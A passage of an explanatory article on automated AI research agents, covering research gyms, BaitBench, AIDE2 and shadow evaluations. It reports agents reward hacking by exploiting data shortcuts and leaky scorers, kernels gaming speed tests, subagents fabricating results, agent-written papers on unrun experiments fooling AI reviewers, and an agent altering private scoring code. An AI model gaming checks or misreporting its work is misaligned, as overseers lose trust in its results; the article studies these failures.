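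Si and colleagues had to block a different leak in their pre-training task. A language model's loss measures how well it predicts each token from the ones before it. If a change to the attention mechanism, which lets the model use other parts of the text, also gives it access to the token it must predict, the loss falls although the model has learned nothing. This happened several times during development. The final check therefore makes the model predict one token at a time, without access to later text. For the post-training task, they keep the validation code in a file that the executor can't read or change.

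Such a leak may be an ordinary bug, but the faulty program still gets the best score, and the next round of the search builds on it.

### Shortcuts in the data

An agent can also leave the scoring code alone and exploit the data. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built three artificial prediction tasks to measure how often this happens. In one, each row of data comes from some source, such as a device, and the value to predict is

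$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the row's features and $b_e$ is an offset peculiar to device $e$. The public test contains the same devices as the training data, so an agent can score well by looking up each device's average. A hidden test contains only new devices, and there the lookup is useless. The second task plants near-copies of training rows in the public test. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can get more than 50% right except by luck.

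Seven agents worked on these tasks, and language-model judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% with repeated devices, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips.

In half the runs, the agents' only instruction was to get the best public score. It's debatable whether looking up a device counts as cheating in those runs, since it would be a sensible method if future data came from the same devices. But the other half included an explicit warning against overlaps and duplicates, and the cheating rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62% to 38%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose slightly. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it had no effect.

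Gemini 3.1 Pro had no recorded cheating in PostTrainBench but took the shortcut in 62% of runs here. A model's rate of cheating on one gym is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on another.

These results suggest that removing opportunities to cheat, for example with hidden data and stricter tests, works better than warning agents in the prompt. METR argues that if developers penalise a model during training whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR considers using the monitor's findings to fix the scoring code more robust. PostTrainBench's penalty doesn't carry this risk because the benchmark doesn't train the agents.

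### The best of 100 useless edits

Even among the BaitBench runs that the judges cleared, about 70% did at least slightly worse on the hidden test than on the public one. This is expected when an agent tries many things and keeps the best, because the top score usually reflects some luck as well as real improvement.

Suppose an agent tries 100 edits that have no true effect, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best edit will look about $2.51 \times 0.3 \approx 0.75$ points better than the baseline.

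| Useless edits tried | Apparent gain of the best one, in points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 |

Noise also hides the edits that work. If one of the 100 edits truly adds 0.3 points, it will score highest only about 8% of the time. Hill-climbing makes this worse because later edits must beat the lucky score. Once a useless edit has shown a gain of 0.75 points, an edit that truly adds 0.3 has about a 7% chance of beating it.

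BaitBench's coin-flip task shows how much the amount of test data matters. Its smallest version has 20 public test rows. The best of 100 independent guesses at 20 coin flips gets about 77% right on average, which looks like a real discovery. The largest version has 20,000 rows, and the best of 100 guesses there gets about 50.9%.

One remedy is to repeat the experiment with different random seeds. Averaging $k$ runs divides the error from training randomness by $\sqrt{k}$, so nine runs of every edit would cut the error from 0.3 to 0.1, and the best useless edit would look only 0.25 points better. That takes nine times as much compute. Rerunning only the winner takes much less, and it works as long as one discards the score that made it win. Prime Intellect does this with eight fixed-seed runs for each claimed speedrun record.

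New seeds do not help if the edit happens to suit the particular test examples, because those stay the same in every run. The total error is then

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{k} + \sigma_{\text{data}}^2}$$

If half the variance in the example comes from the data, nine runs reduce the error only from 0.3 to 0.22. More runs don't reduce the error that comes from the data, so checking for it requires a held-out test like the one in FML-bench. Zou and colleagues report that validation and test improvement on that benchmark differed on average by 0.025 for the best tree search (13% of its average improvement) and 0.045 for OpenEvolve (30%). These are absolute differences, so they include some runs that improved more on the test than on validation.

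An agent's results also vary from one full run to the next. On FML-bench's continual-learning task, the tree search improved on the baseline by 0.349 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.339 over three runs. In PostTrainBench, 1.8 points separate the top three agents, and their scores vary by 1.1 to 2.4 points between runs, so their ranking is very weak evidence of which agent is better.

### Weak baselines and small models

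A gain can hold up on new seeds and new data and still be unimpressive. Si and colleagues' search made its pre-training baseline 1.8 times faster, but human contestants in the speedrun had already produced a program 17 times faster than that baseline. Many changes that help a slow program are probably already in the fast one or no longer make a difference there, so the 1.8-fold speedup doesn't show that the search could improve the contestants' program at all.

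Unequal tuning weakens a baseline less visibly. Suppose a new method and an old one both reach a loss of 3.20 at their best learning rates. An agent tries 20 learning rates for the new method but leaves the old one at its default, where it reaches 3.25. The agent will report an improvement of 0.05 that comes entirely from tuning. A gym still rewards the lower loss, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that the new method is better.

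Human researchers make this mistake too. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen, David Hall and colleagues tested developers' claims that their new optimisers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the usual choice. When they tuned every optimiser carefully, the best ones were about 1.4 times faster than AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion. One of these was Muon, which came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, so the speedrun had produced a real improvement that still helped larger models, though by much less.

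Agents in research gyms have an incentive to experiment on small models because these take less compute to train. Training compute grows roughly with the size of the model times the amount of data, and researchers usually increase both together. A model ten times larger then takes about a hundred times as much compute to train, so an agent can run a hundred small experiments with the compute needed for one check at the larger size.

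Few tests have checked whether agents' own discoveries still work at larger scale, and the results are mixed. The changes that Karpathy's agent found on a 12-layer model also helped on a 24-layer one, and the alignment methods of Chen and colleagues worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but a weak-to-strong method brought no significant improvement in Anthropic's production system. The successful tests covered much smaller increases in size than the one from a gym's models to a frontier model. The optimiser study suggests measuring a gain at several sizes before relying on it.

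### AIDE2 and its hidden grade

An improvement to the agent itself might be more useful than any single solution, since the agent could use it on every later task. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues tested this with AIDE2 in September (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026). Their results are the strongest evidence so far that gains from a scored search can generalise.

AIDE2 has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves programs on a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and agent building. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's scaffold, which is the code around its language model. The models themselves stay fixed throughout, with Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop.

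Each task has a public score, which the inner agent sees as it works, and a private score on hidden data. When its budget runs out, the agent submits one solution per task, and its grade is the average of those solutions' private scores.

The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. Every version gets the same budget in dollars, so a rewrite can't get a better grade by spending more. Keeping the grade separate from the public score matters, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score.

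In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDEhuman, a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two repeat runs also made progress, but the system accepted only two rewrites in one and four in the other.

The inner agent cannot see the private data, but the outer loop uses it to choose among 99 rewrites. The final grade is therefore the best of many and probably somewhat inflated, while AIDEhuman's grade was not selected this way. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise. The seven accepted rewrites added about 0.011 each on average, so one or two may have been accepted by chance.

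The final version also patches a fault in one task's private scoring, where a single failed test case used to crash the whole evaluation. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But the repair could raise the grade without improving the agent's research, and it suggests that the agent's code could affect a part of the evaluation that it should not have been able to access.

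### Four outside benchmarks

For these reasons, benchmarks that played no part in the selection are a better test. They include MLE-bench, FML-bench, ALE-Bench, which consists of optimisation problems from programming contests, and WeatherBench 2, where the agent has to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, which is unlike any of the selection tasks. The table gives averages with standard errors, and higher is better for every benchmark.

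| | ALE-Bench | MLE-bench | FML-bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| After five rewrites | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| After seven rewrites | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| AIDEhuman | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beats the starting agent on all four tests by at least two and a half standard errors, which is good evidence that the gains are real. The selection runs used Gemini 3 Flash, but the runs on FML-bench and WeatherBench 2 used other language models, so the new scaffold does not depend on Gemini 3 Flash.

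The comparison with AIDEhuman is less impressive. The final agent clearly leads on ALE-Bench, but AIDEhuman does no better there than the pared-down agent that AIDE2 started from, so it isn't a demanding baseline on that benchmark. On MLE-bench and FML-bench the differences are within about one standard error. The weather result is more interesting, though it comes from one task with three runs. Both improved agents found nearly the same solution in all three runs, whereas the starting agent and AIDEhuman each found a comparable one in at most one run.

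Zou and colleagues tested several strategies on FML-bench with the same model and number of experiments as the final agent. In the table's units, the simple Autoresearch loop, which keeps whatever scores better, scored 19.2, and AdaptiveSearch scored 20.8. Eight days of automated redesign therefore produced an agent about as good on FML-bench as the simple loop.

### What the rewrites changed

The final agent drafts solutions under five strategies, which range from conservative edits to aggressive rewrites. It usually picks the strategy $j$ with the highest value of

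$$\bar{r}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

where $\bar{r}_j$ is the strategy's average result so far, $n_j$ is how often the agent has tried it and $n$ is the total number of tries. The second term grows for neglected strategies, so the agent returns to them from time to time. On 30% of steps it picks at random instead, favouring strategies whose best result is high. Every five steps, it also takes the best program so far and continues it under a different strategy.

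The other large change was to replace the whole history, which the starting agent put into every prompt, with a short summary. This made prompts about 50 times smaller by the end of a run on ALE-Bench and FML-bench. Shorter prompts cost less, so a budget in dollars covers more experiments. The savings can't explain the gain on FML-bench, which limits the number of experiments. However, five of the starting agent's 54 runs on FML-bench ended early because the history no longer fit into the model's input.

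These changes help an agent manage a long search on any subject, which probably explains why they carry over to weather models. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the new scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the old one. Stronger language models may need this help less, though. On MLE-bench, Fable 5's score with the new scaffold was within one standard error of its score with the old one.

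### Less reward hacking, and an inconclusive test

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, which the grade did not directly penalise. Agents sped up GPU kernels in isolation, and the team then put each kernel into a real training program. They counted it as reward hacking if a kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half of that speed-up in training. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for AIDEhuman.

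With 38 cases, those percentages are 21, 12 and 15 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is encouraging, but the three-case difference from AIDEhuman could easily be chance. The measure also counts any speed-up that doesn't last, whether the agent cheated or just tuned too narrowly. An agent could also lower its rate by finding fewer speed-ups.

All five authors work at Weco, which develops research agents commercially and built the agent used for comparison. A Weco researcher also co-wrote FML-bench. The outside benchmarks make it less likely that the gains come from a favourable choice of tasks, but no independent team has repeated the work yet.

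The title's claim of recursive self-improvement needs some qualification, because in the main run AIDEhuman did all the rewriting, not the agents it improved. In a separate test, Srikanth and colleagues let the agent produced after five rewrites run the outer loop for 50 steps, three times, and compared it with three runs under AIDEhuman. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with AIDEhuman. The improved agent seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much to establish that. The experiment gave no clear sign that a better research agent is better at improving research agents, though that may still turn out to be true.

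## How agents do on research questions that have no score

Every test of AIDE2's rewrites, including the outside ones, produced a score. Someone has to read and judge the results to find out whether skill at raising a score carries over to research that has none. Some developers have used blind peer review for this, as with The AI Scientist's workshop paper. In 2025 the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues object that generated papers are easy to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. A reviewer who has only a few hours may also miss a serious flaw.

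Their alternative is the shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer. The agent can't look up the findings, and the authors have spent months on the question.

### Two questions, six days and $3,000

Both questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was the Toronto group's question about an alarm for harmful changes in data. It concerned TabPFN and similar models, which classify new table rows by reading them alongside labelled examples, without retraining.

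The other came from a group including David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute. They wanted to know whether one can break a language model's persona into traits, then measure and control the traits by changing the model's weights. Suppose a model has weights $w_0$, and fine-tuning it on cheerful text gives it weights $w_1$. The difference

$$d = w_1 - w_0$$

is a direction in the space of weights, and adding some multiple of $d$ to the original weights should make the model more cheerful. The agent had to find out whether different traits can be combined independently, and whether changing them also affects behaviour that nobody trained directly.

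The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had a virtual machine, open access to the web, $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models and further credit for GPUs. It could delegate work to subagents, including a reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and could send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools. The deadline was five days, but Kirgis and colleagues added a sixth when both agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer had rated "Weak Reject". The researchers also patched a bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite.

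### What the original authors thought

Africa graded the persona paper and Viet Nguyen the TabPFN one, using the scales of a conference review.

| | Persona paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

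In the persona run, the agent had no score, so it devised its own. It trained models to be formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical, then measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list for that trait. Africa called this "a weak and potentially circular measure". A model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words, whether or not anything deeper about it has changed. He also thought the agent had hand-picked the five traits, and he saw little use for its method because an existing alternative worked as well.

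Besides the "proof by example", Nguyen objected that the agent's simpler detector was unoriginal, since it seemed to repeat one of two published methods.

The reviewers liked some of the work. Both were impressed by the literature reviews and by the agents' use of hundreds of GPU-hours. Africa was interested in a result about emergent misalignment, in which the broad misbehaviour did not appear when the agent trained a model only on the style of harmful answers.

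The agents did all the engineering themselves apart from the scaffold bug. In the TabPFN run, four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about failures expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. The collaborators were more accurate about the research. Their median estimate was a 30% chance of a weak accept or better, and most expected creativity and judgement to be the problem.

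### Where the research went wrong

After reading the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

1. The agents misjudged what publishable research requires. In the TabPFN run, the agent tested its ideas on artificially altered data and brought in data that had really shifted only for some final experiments.
2. They did not respond creatively when an idea failed. Africa noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".
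3. They did not go back and start again. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never changed direction after that, although it had more than 100 hours left.
4. They misused their resources. Both spent less than half of their model credit, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.
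5. They drifted away from their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

The third failure probably did the most harm. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on one method after five hours. Like the TabPFN agent, it started with its most ambitious hypothesis. When a small experiment gave a poor result, it moved on to something safer without first checking whether the experiment was large enough to detect the effect, as a careful researcher would have.

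An agent that designs its own experiment badly can rule out a good idea without noticing. Hill-climbing in a gym gives some protection against this, because the gym supplies the test. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the underlying cause. Some see a lack of creativity, others a failure of reasoning or an inability to abandon an early belief. The task may also have contributed, since the agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had no answer.

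In a small side experiment after their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to read the logs and improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on single examples and swapped rules without fixing the main problems. AIDE2's outer agent also rewrote a scaffold, but it could grade each rewrite and discard the bad ones. The comparison is only suggestive, because Kirgis and colleagues' experiment was a single attempt with a different model and task.

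### Honest failures

The agents did not cheat in any significant way. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the raw model output and all the submitted code, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Subagents made up or misreported a result five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check, caught it each time. The agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the evidence contradicted them, although seven of the eleven collaborators had expected the agents to select favourable results.

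Africa wrote that the persona results looked like "post hoc choices", so honest reporting did not guarantee a well-planned study. Some collaborators also thought that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking, because it is an easy way to finish a paper. But these agents' record is far better than that of the agents in PostTrainBench and RE-Bench. An agent with no score has less to exploit, though these agents could have tried to deceive their AI reviewers and apparently didn't.

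### Judging research better than producing it

The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. For example, it warned the TabPFN agent against concluding from the failure of six hand-designed statistics that nothing would work. This was the error that Nguyen criticised most severely. The agent had responded to the reviewer's warning by adding caveats.

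Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents may judge research better than they produce it, a difference called a generator-verifier gap. If an AI reviewer were reliable, developers of research gyms could use its verdict as a reward and train agents on questions that have no task metric.

However, both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have rejected them too, so the likelihood ratio is

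$$\frac{P(\text{rejects both} \mid \text{reliable judge})}{P(\text{rejects both} \mid \text{rejects everything})} = \frac{1}{1}$$

and the rejections give no reason to prefer one explanation over the other. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. To separate the two, someone would have to show the reviewer good papers as well. The original groups' own papers would be an obvious place to start.

The detailed criticisms are somewhat better evidence, since a reviewer that rejects blindly would not keep finding the right flaws. But the AI reviewer listed the decisive flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The reviewer also mostly returned "Weak Reject" where the experts gave clearer rejections. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the outside tools, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its praise too much weight. *How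 Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* similarly concludes that this tool "cannot be trusted in isolation".

Reviewers that read only the manuscript are especially easy to fool. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an adversarial study called BadScientist, in which AI review systems accepted up to 82% of the papers that agents wrote about experiments they had never run. It also describes an audit in which detection accuracy rose from 53.7% to 81.5% when the auditor could see files from the research process as well as the manuscript. A judge that can inspect and rerun the work may therefore be a more realistic source of reward than one that only reads papers.

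### How much two rejections can establish

Two failures are weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed. If the chance of success on each question were 30%, as the collaborators estimated, an agent would fail both $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of the time. Even an agent that succeeded half the time would fail both 25% of the time. The scores and logs add a good deal of evidence, because neither paper came close to succeeding and the same problems appeared in both runs.

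The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own way of answering the questions. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review. That may be a fair criticism, but someone attached to his own approach might also react that way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that members of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. They have released the reviews, along with the logs and paper from the project that is now public, so other experts can judge for themselves.

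Time and money probably don't explain the result. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing power, but they had advised on the agents' budget, which was large enough for the one question each agent received. The agents left much of that budget unspent, and the reviewers complained about which experiments the agents chose rather than how many they ran.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw was to blame. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending the $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Most of the money went on trying different hypotheses, before the agent began a larger test of one candidate. It used a real dataset whose contents had shifted, which was a clear improvement, and it honestly reported a negative finding. But its experiments were again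 too small, and it made no new contribution.

Newer models may do better. In pilot runs, Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning produced much worse papers, so the result depends on the model's abilities. Kirgis and colleagues plan a larger set of shadow evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. The published results cover neither Opus 5 nor Fable 5, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra.

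A separate benchmark, *Into the Unknown* (2026), gives agents, including Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, unlimited time to work on open scientific problems. Its developers found in early experiments that agents often stopped before they had a complete submission, so they now restart any agent that ends its session and tell it to assess its progress so far. Giving up early may therefore be a wider problem than the two runs of Opus 4.8 could show.

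### OpenAI's count of its own tasks

Two reports from November 2026 cover far more work, but they measure different things. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update to its September report, estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

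These are real tasks that researchers gave to agents, so they represent laboratory work better than a gym does. But they are parts of projects that people had already planned, and an agent can complete many of them without deciding what a project should investigate. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and both the task lengths and the success rates are estimates.

The increase may also partly reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegated. If agents always completed 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, then increasing the share of easy tasks from 22% to 60% would raise the overall success rate from 23% to 46%, even though the agents hadn't improved. That would be a very large shift in tasks over seven months, so it probably doesn't explain the whole increase. OpenAI warned about this effect, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan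 casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

Success depends heavily on the type of work. In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the Russian technology site iXBT gives two figures in addition to OpenAI's headline ones, one for technical questions and one for building environments.

| Type of task | Completed by agents on their own |
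|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs trained models for users | 25% |

This pattern doesn't match the division between work with a score and work without one. Agents did worst on code for running models, even though a script can test much of that code for correct output and speed. In broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, which has no obvious metric, and 43% for research infrastructure. One reason could be that these agents had to satisfy a colleague's request, whereas an agent in a gym can make a hundred attempts and keep the best. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, agents did all the engineering, but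 they wrote fairly small experiments of their own and did not have to work inside a large company's systems.

OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pre-training researchers credited every core idea to people, as Infobae reports. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

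These are recollections from people who use the tools every day, and it's hard to say who first had an idea in a conversation. Still, they suggest that agents have begun to contribute to ideas in at least one area. Staff also told OpenAI that agents remain weak at research judgement and planning experiments. TechRadar reports that work can look finished and still contain mistakes that need a lot of correction.

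### Twelve weeks on alphaXiv

In the second report, agents had much more freedom. From 19 August to 12 November 2026, alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, let agents from 35 laboratories share a preprint server and chat rooms. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, says Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv led the study. The agents produced 936 studies with code and data. People set the topics and budgets and supplied the hardware, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and most experiments used language models with at most 14 billion parameters.

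Agents had no task metric to raise. They formed their own hypotheses, designed the experiments and checked one another's work. In the first laboratory to join, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. One laboratory started a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers, and the reviewers could rerun the experiments.

Two AI judges rated 202 agent papers and comparable recent preprints by people, without knowing who had written which. The iXBT article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* gives the average scores out of 10.

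| Criterion | Agent papers | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour of the experiments | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

This is almost the reverse of Africa's and Nguyen's reviews, in which originality scored one point higher than quality on both papers. The tasks may explain some of the difference. An agent on alphaXiv could choose a modest hypothesis it knew how to test, while the shadow agents had to answer someone else's difficult question. The organisers noticed that their agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests.

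The judges may account for the rest. A language model may give higher scores for thorough documentation and careful wording, which agents produce easily. Africa complained that the same kind of wording hid what the agent had done. If the AI judges favour AI-written papers on every criterion, the human lead in novelty and significance is larger than the table shows. Correcting for a one-point bias, for instance, would raise the lead in novelty from 0.4 to 1.4 and still leave the agents a point ahead on rigour.

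There is also direct evidence that reading a paper isn't enough to judge it. When important criticisms were tested by rerunning the code and comparing the data, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*. The judges' high scores for rigour would be more convincing if human experts had rerun a sample of the papers.

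The study has not been peer reviewed, and Báo Mới notes that the laboratories themselves reported how much their staff had intervened. The organisers also had to sort through the papers to decide which results deserved attention. Even so, agents can evidently do a lot of small, checkable research without a metric. The failures in the shadow evaluations may be due as much to the difficulty of the questions as to the missing score.

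### If people choose the questions

People who trust metrics can accept all these findings and still argue that a laboratory doesn't need agents to do open-ended research. Researchers can choose the questions, turn them into problems with a score, and leave the experiments to agents. The automated alignment researchers already work this way. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the skills they tested may not be the ones that limit AI progress.

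But the shadow evaluations show how much people would have to supply. Human experts chose both questions, and the agents still failed. For the TabPFN question, people could also collect real datasets, mark which changes reduce accuracy, and score a detector by how well it separates harmful changes from harmless ones. An agent could then hill-climb on that score. However, whoever prepared the task would have made most of the decisions the agent got wrong, including which data count as a fair test. The persona question would be harder to turn into a scored task, because researchers would first have to agree on what a trait is and how to measure it.

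Agents might eventually do this preparation too. But it resembles building environments for training and evaluation, a task at which OpenAI's agents currently succeed only 29% of the time.

How much this division of labour could speed up a laboratory depends on $f$, the term in Amdahl's law for the share of research time spent on scorable work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research, and nobody seems to have measured it. OpenAI's success rates measure how well agents do on the tasks they receive, but not what share of all research those tasks make up.

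Anthropic's index of its own research comes somewhat closer, though it measures who leads the work rather than whether the work has a score. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. As a rough guide, if 26% of research time disappeared and nothing else changed, research would go $1/(1 - 0.26) \approx 1.35$ times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because agents also speed up work that people lead, or smaller, if people spend the saved time checking results.

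Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for AI as Normal Technology, expect that even if agents learn to do open-ended research, other limits will appear, such as a shortage of computing power or the need for data from physical experiments. Some may be hard to foresee. They point out that few people realised how important good reinforcement-learning environments would be until those environments proved useful.

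Model progress is weak evidence of how much agents have sped up research so far. On OpenAI's internal version of a capabilities index, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. TechRadar cautions that the two versions use different benchmarks. The difference is modest, but agent use at OpenAI grew elevenfold between May and October, too recently for much of its effect to have reached finished models.

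A laboratory could estimate $f$, the number this argument depends on, fairly easily from its own records. OpenAI already sorts research tasks by type and by how long a person would need. If it also recorded which tasks had an automatic check that researchers trusted, and how much time people spent on everything else, outsiders would have a first measurement of $f$.
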